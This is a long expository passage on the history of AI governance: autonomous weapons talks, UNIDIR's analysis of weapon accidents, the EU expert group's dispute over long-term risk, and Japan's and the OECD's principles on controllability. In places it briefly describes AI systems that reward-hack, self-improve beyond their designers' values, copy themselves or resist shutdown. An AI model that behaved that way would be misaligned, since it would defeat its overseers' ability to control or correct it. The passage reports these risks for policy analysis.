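
Russell considered the claim about accuracy the most serious argument in favour of the weapons, but thought it assumed that armies would use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If each attack killed half as many civilians but there were ten times as many attacks, five times as many civilians would die. More groups might also have the weapons and use them against different targets. He came to think campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental targeting. As the technology gets better at recognising people, Sharkey's objection weakens and Russell's becomes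 stronger.

Russell's favourite precedent was biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons could become a cheap means of mass extermination, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up, because armies expect them to be useful in ordinary battles.

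### The expert group and *Slaughterbots*

After the 2015 meeting, Russell and other supporters of a treaty decided presentations were not enough. In July they published an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed. In 2016 the parties to the convention set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.

Despite its name, the Group of Governmental Experts is made up of state delegations, and most delegates are not scientists. In 2019 the parties still only "encouraged" delegations to include legal, technological and military experts. Scientists without a place on a delegation could speak by invitation, through a campaign group with permission to attend, or at a side event. They had been prominent at the earlier informal meetings, which did not have to reach agreement, but the group had to adopt its reports by consensus, and delegates drafted them.

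The short film *Slaughterbots*, which Russell helped to make, premiered during the convention's meetings in November 2017. The Future of Life Institute funded it. Russell was frustrated that journalists illustrated stories about autonomous weapons with the robots from the *Terminator* films, which suggested that the weapons were science fiction and that the danger was a conscious machine that hated people. He wanted the film to show the actual problem. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a weapon built as a tiny quadcopter. In the other, unknown attackers use such weapons to kill members of the US Congress and university students.

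Millions of people watched the film online, and images from it began to replace the Terminator in press coverage. Russell reports that many of his AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real. He thinks their mistake reflects the state of the technology, though it may equally reflect the quality of the film.

When Russell gave a presentation at the meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The campaigners had earlier made a similar estimate. A Turkish company had presented its Kargu attack drone that same year. Russell cites a 2021 UN report on the use of Kargu drones against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 as proof that such weapons exist. The ambassador's forecast looks badly wrong, although public information does not always establish how far people were involved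 in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### How autonomous weapons could fail

Most of this debate concerned weapons that worked as intended. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, thought delegates were neglecting the risks of weapons behaving in unintended ways. It held a side event on these risks on the first day of the 2016 meeting, where UNIDIR's John Borrie asked whether "meaningful human control" also had a safety dimension. Campaigners and some states used that phrase for the human role they wanted to require, but governments had not agreed on a definition.

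UNIDIR developed the point later that year in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the fifth paper in a series. It defined an accident as a case in which an autonomous weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or causes harm at an unintended time or place. Under this definition, a weapon that merely fails to fire has malfunctioned but has not caused an accident.

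The first failure mechanism comes from research on industrial disasters. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in so many ways that operators cannot easily tell which one has failed. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between parts, so a fault in one immediately affects the next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings contradicted their understanding of how the plant could work. UNIDIR expected at least some autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled.

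Machine learning makes such hidden interactions harder to find, because a trained network's behaviour depends on relationships among internal values that even its operators do not fully understand. In 2016 nobody could formally prove how such a network would behave, so developers had to rely on testing. Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted much more testing before selling them. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent test for a weapon, which would also face an enemy trying to jam or deceive it.

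Safety also competes with military advantage. A commander might order radio silence to preserve surprise, but operators could then no longer monitor a weapon or shut it down if it behaved dangerously. A predictable weapon is safer for friendly troops but easier for an enemy to counter.

Backups can also cause accidents, because they add components that may interact in unexpected ways and because people may take more risks when they feel protected. Russell suggested sending three weapons instead of one. If each works 80 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. But three copies of the same program are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same unfamiliar scene, and if they mistake a bus for a tank, sending three is worse than sending one.

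Delegates often treated a human supervisor as a backup. UNIDIR replied that automation usually changes a person's job instead of making it easier. Supervisors have very little time to notice a rare fault, understand it and react, often with little information about what the machine is doing. They also tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer with the authority to stop an attack might therefore be unable to do so. UNIDIR warned that supervisors could become "designated scapegoats" for machines they could not reasonably understand. This is a good reply to those who thought existing law left no gap in accountability, because even if the law identifies a responsible person, punishing that person does little to prevent the next accident.

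The last mechanism came directly from technical AI safety. Like the White House that autumn, UNIDIR reproduced the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot. It applied two of them to weapons. In one, a weapon might move from an area where it may attack any unidentified vehicle to one where an ambulance is on the road, and fail to recognise that the situation has changed. UNIDIR also retold a story, which it admitted might be apocryphal, about a network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. It called this "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective. The story is a better example of the ambulance problem, because the network would seem to work until the weather changed.

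UNIDIR's evidence came mostly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, since few if any weapons in 2016 were autonomous in a general sense. This evidence makes accidents with autonomous weapons plausible but is not enough to estimate how often they would happen. Some researchers are more optimistic about dangerous technology because organisations such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews have fewer accidents than expected. UNIDIR doubted that these organisations' methods would work for machines that operate largely without human oversight.

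UNIDIR set out three options. States could prohibit the weapons, or suspend their introduction until they had agreed on safety standards and a way to verify them, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to introduce a weapon. They could create technical standards for testing and evaluation without a ban. Or they could at least discuss accidents in their existing talks. The institute wrote that the prospects for a prohibition "seem dim".

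### Requests and principles compared

The expert group drafted ten guiding principles in August 2018. That November the parties endorsed them but could not agree to start work on a legal instrument, according to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. The group added one more principle in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven at their 13–15 November meeting. CCW's *Final report* (2019) lists them as (a) to (k). The table shows each of the experts' main requests beside the nearest principle.

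| Request | Nearest principle | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons that select and attack people by themselves (Russell, ICRAC) | (a) Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons | No ban or new restriction |
| Explicitly require meaningful human control (ICRAC) | (b) People retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons; (c) human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law | No minimum amount of control |
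| Prove safety first, or create standards for testing (UNIDIR) | (g) Developers assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment | No common standard or outside check |
| Prevent cheap weapons of mass destruction (Russell) | (f) States consider proliferation, terrorism and hacking when they develop or acquire weapons | No limit on type or number |
| Agree on firebreaks between rival systems (Scharre) | None | Omitted |
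| Consider whether to arm AI that people may not be able to control (Russell) | None | Omitted |
| Stop thinking of the weapons as Terminators (Russell) | (i) Policy should not anthropomorphise the technology | Close match |

Principle (g) shows that accident risk had at least entered the official text. It covers emerging technologies "in any weapons systems", which is broad, but each state can decide for itself what counts as adequate mitigation. Principle (c), the 2019 addition, comes closest to human control. However, it allows the interaction to "take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, so a state could argue that careful design and testing were sufficient and that nobody needed to approve individual attacks. Principle (d) requires a responsible chain of command, but not one whose members can understand the weapon. (A UN panel on digital cooperation called for human accountability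 in the same year.)

These scientists' requests had little influence on the remaining principles. Principle (e) repeats the duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Principle (h) calls for considering how the technology might help armies comply with the law, as the Americans and British had argued. Under principle (j), the parties' work should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and under principle (k), the convention is an appropriate place to deal with the issue. Even the close match on Terminators may have had little to do with Russell, because opponents of a ban also had reason to prefer less alarming language.

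The group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". This made them easier to accept, because neither supporters nor opponents of a treaty had to give anything up.

Russell and some opponents of a ban looked for a compromise in late 2019, when Tegmark invited a small group to his house in Boston. They considered banning only weapons below a certain size and explosive payload, following the model of the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. This would have ruled out swarms of tiny drones while allowing autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thought it better than nothing, but he worried that it would mean conceding that machines may select people to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing to make the permitted weapons smaller.

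### From the principles to the 2026 review conference

In 2021 the expert group considered a binding treaty, a political declaration, a clarification of existing law, and taking no further legal measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group could not reach consensus on any conclusions. In 2022, Russell predicted that the work would move to the UN General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a resolution.

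The UN General Assembly became more active. Its resolution 78/241 led to a report on autonomous weapons by the Secretary-General in July 2024. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Such a resolution shows what most governments want, but the convention's parties still decide by consensus.

Those parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents.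 The *Guardian* mostly blames Russia, which it says obstructed the talks from the first day, and describes the American delegates as reluctant to accept a treaty but looking for a compromise.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November, after delegates spent hours arguing over a few words. Some objected to "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to draft it by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

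Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, as Russell did, and also those whose effects are unpredictable. The second prohibition would address much of UNIDIR's concern about accidents. Tegmark complained that states had again agreed only to talk, although "killer robots are already here".

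The agreement is more than the parties managed in 2021, because they now have a common task and a deadline. But Russia and the United States can still block the result in 2028, so some observers want states to prepare a process outside the convention, like the one that produced the cluster munitions ban. A majority could probably agree on a treaty quickly that way, but the main military powers might refuse to join. Russell's own example of a way around consensus was the nuclear test ban treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996 after it had stalled in a consensus body. Thirty years later, that treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

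## The European Union's expert group and long-term risk

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also worked by consensus, but its members were 52 people whom the Commission had chosen, not states. It published a draft of its ethics guidelines, which included a passage on long-term risk, in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. Some of those involved later described what happened between the draft and the final text.

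### Who sat on the group

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and then to recommend policies and investments to the EU and its member states. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She knew the work well but also had an interest in defending it. She reports that the members came from 28 countries and that 44 per cent were women.

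In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 seats, exactly half. Ten members came from organisations for consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, thought industry had too many seats and complained that no academic expert on data protection had one.

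At least two members had a strong interest in long-term risk. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who studies consciousness, wrote openly about his time on the group. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, but he doesn't appear in Klöver and Fanta's account of the dispute.

Under the rules of procedure, the group would vote only if it could not reach consensus. Any member could refuse to sign the result and publish a dissenting opinion instead. The Commission wanted a first draft within six months and a revised one three months later, a timetable that members criticised.

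### The passage in the December draft

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed five "critical concerns": identification of people without their consent, AI systems that people mistake for humans, large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

The group began its passage on long-term risk by conceding that all existing AI worked in a single domain and needed skilled people to specify its targets precisely. It then gave three examples of what might come later and explained them in footnotes.

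The first was artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experiences. The group warned that this could cause a great deal of suffering among the machines, some of which might need rights. The second was artificial moral agents, systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it hard to keep humans responsible. The third was "unsupervised recursively self-improving" AGI. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, the more powerful successors it developed might not keep them. American officials had included the same problem in their 2016 research plan.

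The group thought these scenarios might be very improbable but could do very great harm, so it recommended spending resources on reducing the uncertainty about them. This is close to the insurance argument that Russell and colleagues had made. The group weakened the argument by bringing in "black swans", which it described in another footnote as rare events whose probability nobody can calculate scientifically. If AGI is such an event, the group had no good basis for calling it improbable.

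Putting the three examples together probably didn't help either. The suffering of conscious machines and the escape of self-improving systems from control are separate risks, and either could occur without the other. Members who found talk of suffering machines absurd had a reason to oppose the whole passage, including the part on control, a problem safety researchers had been working on for years.

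In a note at the head of the list, the group said that its members had not agreed on how far any of the five areas raised concerns. It added a second note above the long-term passage only, calling that passage "highly controversial". In both notes, the group asked the public for comments on these points.

### More than 500 comments

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the official page for the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Representatives of the member states had also given their views at a meeting on 22 January.

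According to Smuha, the comments on AGI and artificial moral agents were the most blatantly irreconcilable. Some respondents wanted the guidelines to cover the subject and others wanted it left out, and the expert group's members were divided in the same way. The consultation therefore could not settle the question.

One of the objectors was the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called the long-term concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and asked the group to leave them out. It quoted Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, who thought a scientist building Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was as likely as someone accidentally building the space station out of Lego.

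Versace's comparison misses the argument in the footnote. As Smuha points out, several laboratories were deliberately trying to build AGI. The group worried that they might succeed and then find that the system's values had changed. The think tank also made a fairer request, that the group include speculative benefits if it insisted on including speculative risks.

On the other side, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström commented on the draft in January. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), he recalls later preparing text with Metzinger, none of which reached the final version. The summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) covers practical methods, such as learning from the cybersecurity community and promoting a culture of responsibility. It does not mention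 the long-term passage, although CSER might have seemed its natural defender. The omission fits the caution that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described in the centre's evidence to parliaments.

### What the group kept in April

The members argued about AGI and moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting, on 18 and 19 March 2019. Smuha writes that most of them accepted the need to assess long-term risks. They disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks.

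The final text of 8 April follows this division closely. The group kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, including its remark that AI was still limited to single domains and its reference to black swans. It replaced the recommendation to invest resources with a milder call for regular assessments. It also moved the examples from the main text to a footnote and dropped the explanations. According to the footnote, as quoted by Klöver and Fanta, some members thought that strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could be long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

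Between December and April, the whole list of critical concerns also moved from the end of the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to the end of the guidelines, after examples of AI's benefits.

A paragraph on long-term concerns survived, so Klöver and Fanta overstated the cut when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote. But readers of the main text alone would learn only that such concerns existed, not what they were. The worst loss was the explanation of how a self-improving system might stop sharing its designers' values. Readers new to the idea could have used that explanation to judge whether the "many others" were right.

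The evidence suggests that the companies were not to blame for this. Klöver and Fanta say that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Their report quotes neither academic, so it gives only one side of the story. Still, Smuha separately gives AGI as an example of a dispute in which members often did not divide by professional background.

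The consensus rule made such a threat powerful, because a few determined opponents could get a passage removed or weakened. The supporters could also have threatened to leave, but they wanted guidelines and might have ended up with none.

### Metzinger's complaint about red lines

Industry was more to blame in a second dispute, over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group had asked Metzinger to draw these up with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held several workshops and proposed, among other things, ruling out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

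According to Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, numerous industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger (2019) took his complaint to the European Parliament on 19 March, the day the group's last meeting ended. In his slides, he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and said that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

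Metzinger repeated the charge in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies organise debates about ethics to delay binding laws. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* show that he also considered "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because, in his view, only people can be trustworthy. He still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but he objected that the group had destroyed their substance on long-term risks and concrete applications. Haggstrom agreed with both the praise and the complaint.

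Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology industry's lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them, but in her own statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough by a very diverse group.

Smuha offers the fullest defence. She argues that the consensus rule stopped any one interest from imposing its views, and points out that every member signed and none wrote a dissenting opinion. In her view, critics who wanted binding guidelines were wrong to blame the group, because the Commission had told it to write non-binding ones. She also quotes a passage from the final text under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be traded off against other aims. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development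 and use of the system "should not proceed in that form".

That passage is a good reply to the claim that nothing non-negotiable was left, but it is a weak substitute for a red line because it doesn't name any use of AI. A company that scores citizens can tell itself it has found an acceptable trade-off, which it could not do if the guidelines said not to score citizens. Smuha's point about consensus is also only half right. The consensus rule did stop companies from forcing wording into the text, but it also helped anyone who wanted wording left out.

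Some of the softening also happened before the text was public. The December draft already used the heading "critical concerns", and it mostly called for transparency and, ideally, a chance to opt out when citizen scoring was confined to a limited area of life.

The Commission presented the guidelines as an opportunity rather than a set of limits. According to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), its vice-president Andrus Ansip said on the day of publication that "Ethical AI is a win-win proposition" and hoped it would give Europe a competitive advantage. The Commission later refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, which reports the refusal, adds that Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat,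 also took money from technology companies, although it had pushed for red lines.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The group moved towards binding law sooner than Metzinger's article might suggest. In June 2019 it published its second text, which made 33 recommendations. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for it. The group asked the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it wanted the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and oversight before use. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* describes the approach as risk-based governance, in which stricter duties apply to riskier uses.

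The Commission's next step, a White Paper in February 2020, disappointed many of the group's members. Two ethicists in the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The group finished its work that July, after companies and other organisations had tried out its checklist for developers. On the group's official page, the Commission credits the guidelines' seven requirements with "guiding the upcoming legislative steps".

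The resulting law, the AI Act of 2024, largely supports that claim. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements. Five have close counterparts in the Act's duties for high-risk systems: human oversight, technical robustness, data governance, transparency and accountability. Non-discrimination appears more narrowly, mainly as a duty to check training data for bias. The Act leaves social and environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes. Legislators cite the guidelines by name in the preamble and list all seven requirements.

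This is much better evidence of influence than most advisers can offer, but it doesn't show that the Act would have lacked human oversight or transparency without the group. EU data protection law already contained versions of both, and an expert group at the OECD was drafting similar principles in the same months. The scope of the duties was also still unsettled in 2026, when the Commission was consulting on which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports.

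The red lines had a stranger history. Having dropped out of the guidelines, several of them came back as law.

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Transparency and, ideally, an opt-out when used in a limited area | Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Automatic identification by face | Strong concern unless law or core values clearly justify it | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
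| AI in disguise | Developers should make sure people know or can check | Duty to tell people |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | None, since the Act excludes military uses |

The Act's rules on prohibited practices have applied since 2 February 2025 (IDPC, 2025). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system followed on 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Metzinger and Bergmann may deserve some of the credit, as may the group's June recommendations, members of the European Parliament and the civil society groups that campaigned for bans. If companies hoped to avoid binding rules by talking about ethics, they delayed those rules by a few years at most.

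### Where the rules on general-purpose models came from

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold of 2023. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

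The expert group had very little influence on these rules. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, although the guidelines were by then two years old. Member states started to discuss such systems later that year. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious, and the stricter tier came out of the negotiations of 2023. That tier could not have come from the group's surviving paragraph on long-term concerns, which contained no threshold and no duty for developers.

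Legislators did take up some of the same dangers. The Act's preamble lists possible systemic risks, including problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last of these is close to a risk the expert group raised in its footnote of December 2018, AGI that develops its own successor, which the group had said seemed to belong to "the very distant future". But the legislators credited "international approaches", not their own expert group. They were probably thinking of the AI safety summit that Britain held in November 2023, a month before they agreed on the Act.

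In April 2019 the expert group called for regular assessments of long-term concerns but did not say who should carry them out, and it disbanded fifteen months later. The EU's AI Act gives part of that job to a panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert the Commission if they suspect a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

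## AI principles at the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO

The European Commission could follow its experts' guidelines with a proposal for a law. Most international organisations cannot propose laws, so when they ask experts about AI, the result is usually soft law, meaning principles or recommendations that governments agree to follow as best they can, without legal obligation. Governments first adopted a text of this kind on AI in May 2019, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies. The text goes back to a Japanese proposal that treated human control of AI as a separate principle, but the adopted version did not. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own text in November 2021.

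### Japan's proposal

Japan's communications ministry began to gather experts on AI in early 2015, as Kozuka describes in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*. The first group had 12 members, including engineers and economists but no lawyers. A larger one, with 47 members and separate sub-groups on the economy, society and legal risks, met from February to June 2016. The ministry, which is responsible for telecommunications, wanted to know what would happen once AI systems could interact with each other over networks.

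In April 2016, while the larger group was still meeting, Japan hosted the technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported beforehand that Japan wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". It mentioned predictions that AI would overtake the human brain by 2045, and growing demand for ways to stop AI programs from running out of control.

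Sanae Takaichi, Japan's Minister of Internal Affairs and Communications, presented eight principles in her ministry's one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. Controllability meant "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". Safety meant taking care that a system would not endanger the lives or bodies of its users or anyone else. The other six were transparency, user assistance, security, privacy, ethics and accountability. The White House's workshops and the paper by Amodei and colleagues both came later, so the ministry can't have taken the idea of human control from either.

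The G7 ministers agreed to keep discussing the subject. In October 2016 the Japanese ministry set up a third group to write a fuller version, under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. Its 34 members included the heads of NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, IBM Japan and Microsoft Japan. A committee under Susumu Hirano, a dean at Chuo University, worked on the principles.

### Softer wording, better explanations

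The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* came out on 28 July 2017, with nine principles instead of eight. The new principle, collaboration, concerned making AI systems work together. Controllability and safety remained, but the wording had changed. In 2016 the ministry had spoken of "ensuring" controllability by humans. Under the 2017 draft, developers should "pay attention to" controllability, and either humans or "other trustworthy AI systems" could supervise.

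The plan had also become less ambitious legally. The drafters described the guidelines as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law" and wrote that regulation was not an appropriate aim while the technology was still developing. (The newspaper may have overstated what the ministry wanted in 2016, since the one-page proposal doesn't mention compliance.) Kozuka thinks the drafters feared that early rules would stifle the technology but still wanted the public to trust it. He suggests that the guidelines might also serve as a "safe harbour", because a developer who had followed them could show good faith if something went wrong. The guidelines leave open who is liable for harm and don't mention enforcement.

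The comments under each principle are much more specific than the principles. Under controllability, the drafters advised developers to assess risks in advance, for example by running experiments in a laboratory or in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They listed reward hacking among the risks to look for, citing Amodei and colleagues. For methods of checking a system, they cited the research priorities published with the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They also advised developers to consider whether people could effectively monitor a system, shut it down, disconnect it from networks or repair it. Technical safety research had therefore reached an official Japanese text within about a year, as it had reached the White House report.

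The safety principle covers only harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices", meaning the parts with which a machine moves or acts on its surroundings. It applies to a robot arm that hits a worker, but apparently not to a program that gives dangerous medical advice, unless the program also controls a device. The controllability principle has no such limit, which made it more important for long-term risk.

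The drafters expected their definition of AI to apply mainly to the narrow systems already in use, but they wrote in a footnote that it could also cover AGI if the system changed its own outputs or programs by learning. The subject may have come up because one member of the group, Hiroshi Yamakawa, led a non-profit that was trying to build AGI modelled on the brain. The footnote does not address the American dispute about when AGI would arrive, because the principles would apply whenever it did.

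That approach works only if the principles also suit very capable systems, and one exemption does not suit them. To respect academic freedom, the guidelines do not cover development in closed spaces such as secure laboratories. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, which can't do much damage until it leaves the laboratory. But if a system might resist control, people would need to know about the problem while the system was still in the laboratory, and the exemption is safe only if the laboratory can contain it.

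Other parts of the Japanese government soon took up the subject. The group's informal status had let it discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which were other ministries' responsibility, and those ministries held their own studies. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office started a separate group on principles, which produced the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019. Ichikawa (2025) lists them among Japan's national guidelines. The communications ministry's draft had more success abroad.

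### The OECD's expert group

Takaichi had suggested the OECD as a place to continue the debate. In October 2017 the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris, where two members of the ministry's group presented the draft guidelines. Officials later traced the whole sequence in the Internet Governance Forum session *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Karine Perset of the OECD said these early events had produced a fairly broad consensus in favour of high-level principles.

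In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital economy policy, on which member governments sit, agreed to form an expert group. Government delegations and the OECD's advisory committees for business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community nominated most of the members, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the trade union committee (TUAC). The OECD invited the rest.

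The OECD listed 55 members of its expert group, 33 of whom represented a country or the European Commission. Most of the 33 were officials, though some were academics. The chair, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that would turn the group's work into a recommendation. Unlike the European Commission's expert group, the OECD's included people from many of the governments that would have to approve its text. Cash and colleagues would expect their involvement to make the advice more useful to governments and less independent of them.

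Sudoh and Hirano, who had chaired the two Japanese groups, both represented Japan. The invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind, whose companies were both trying to build AGI. The list includes nobody from Bostrom's institute, CSER or MIRI, the organisations best known for raising long-term risk, although the subject could still have come up.

The group met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. The digital economy committee then drafted a recommendation based on the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, a year after the process began. The 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for a total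 of 42 countries (OECD, 2019).

The experts' contribution is easiest to see in the definitions. According to the OECD's summary of their deliberations, they produced a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life, from design to operation. The adopted text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), covers both subjects. It defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Most researchers would have accepted this definition in 2018, but it leaves out a possibility that worried safety researchers, that a system might come to pursue objectives nobody had chosen.

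### What became of controllability

The OECD's recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI, and five recommendations for governments. The fourth principle, "robustness, security and safety", is that AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Developers and operators should keep records that make a system's results traceable, and should manage risks at every stage.

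Controllability does not appear as a separate principle or as part of this one. The table shows how the wording changed from Japan's first proposal to the OECD's current text.

| Text | Human control | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's proposal, April 2016 | "Ensuring" controllability by humans | No danger to anyone's life or body |
| Japan's draft guidelines, July 2017 | "Pay attention to" controllability, including shutdown, disconnection and repair | No harm to life, body or property through physical devices |
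| OECD, May 2019 | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", as appropriate to the context | No unreasonable safety risk |
| OECD, revised May 2024 | Safeguards such as human agency and oversight, and ways to override, repair or decommission a system | No unreasonable safety or security risk |

The phrase "capacity for human determination" comes from the 2019 principle on human-centred values and fairness, where it is an example of how to protect rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. A bank could satisfy it by letting an employee review a loan application that a program had refused. This safeguard concerns a person's say over a particular decision, whereas Japan's guidelines had concerned whether anyone could stop the system.

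The 2019 text does touch on switching systems off. Under its definition of an AI system's life cycle, the decision to retire a system may be made at any point while it is in operation. This presupposes that the system can be retired, which developers were supposed to check under Japan's earlier guidelines.

The adopted text does not mention AGI either. Its preamble says that the nature of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee", and the text recommends that governments consider "long-term public investment" in research on trustworthy AI. Here "long-term" describes the investment, not the risk. Governments could spend this money on research into controlling very capable systems or on almost any other research related to trustworthy AI.

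At the Internet Governance Forum, Valeria Milanes of the Argentine Association for Civil Rights said that civil society representatives had submitted twelve guidelines to the OECD. The last, like Japan's proposal, called for an off switch. This "termination obligation" requires an institution to terminate its AI system if human control is no longer possible. But an institution that has lost control of a system may not be able to terminate it, so Japan's wording, which asked developers to check beforehand, was better. Either proposal could have given the OECD a starting point for a clause on control.

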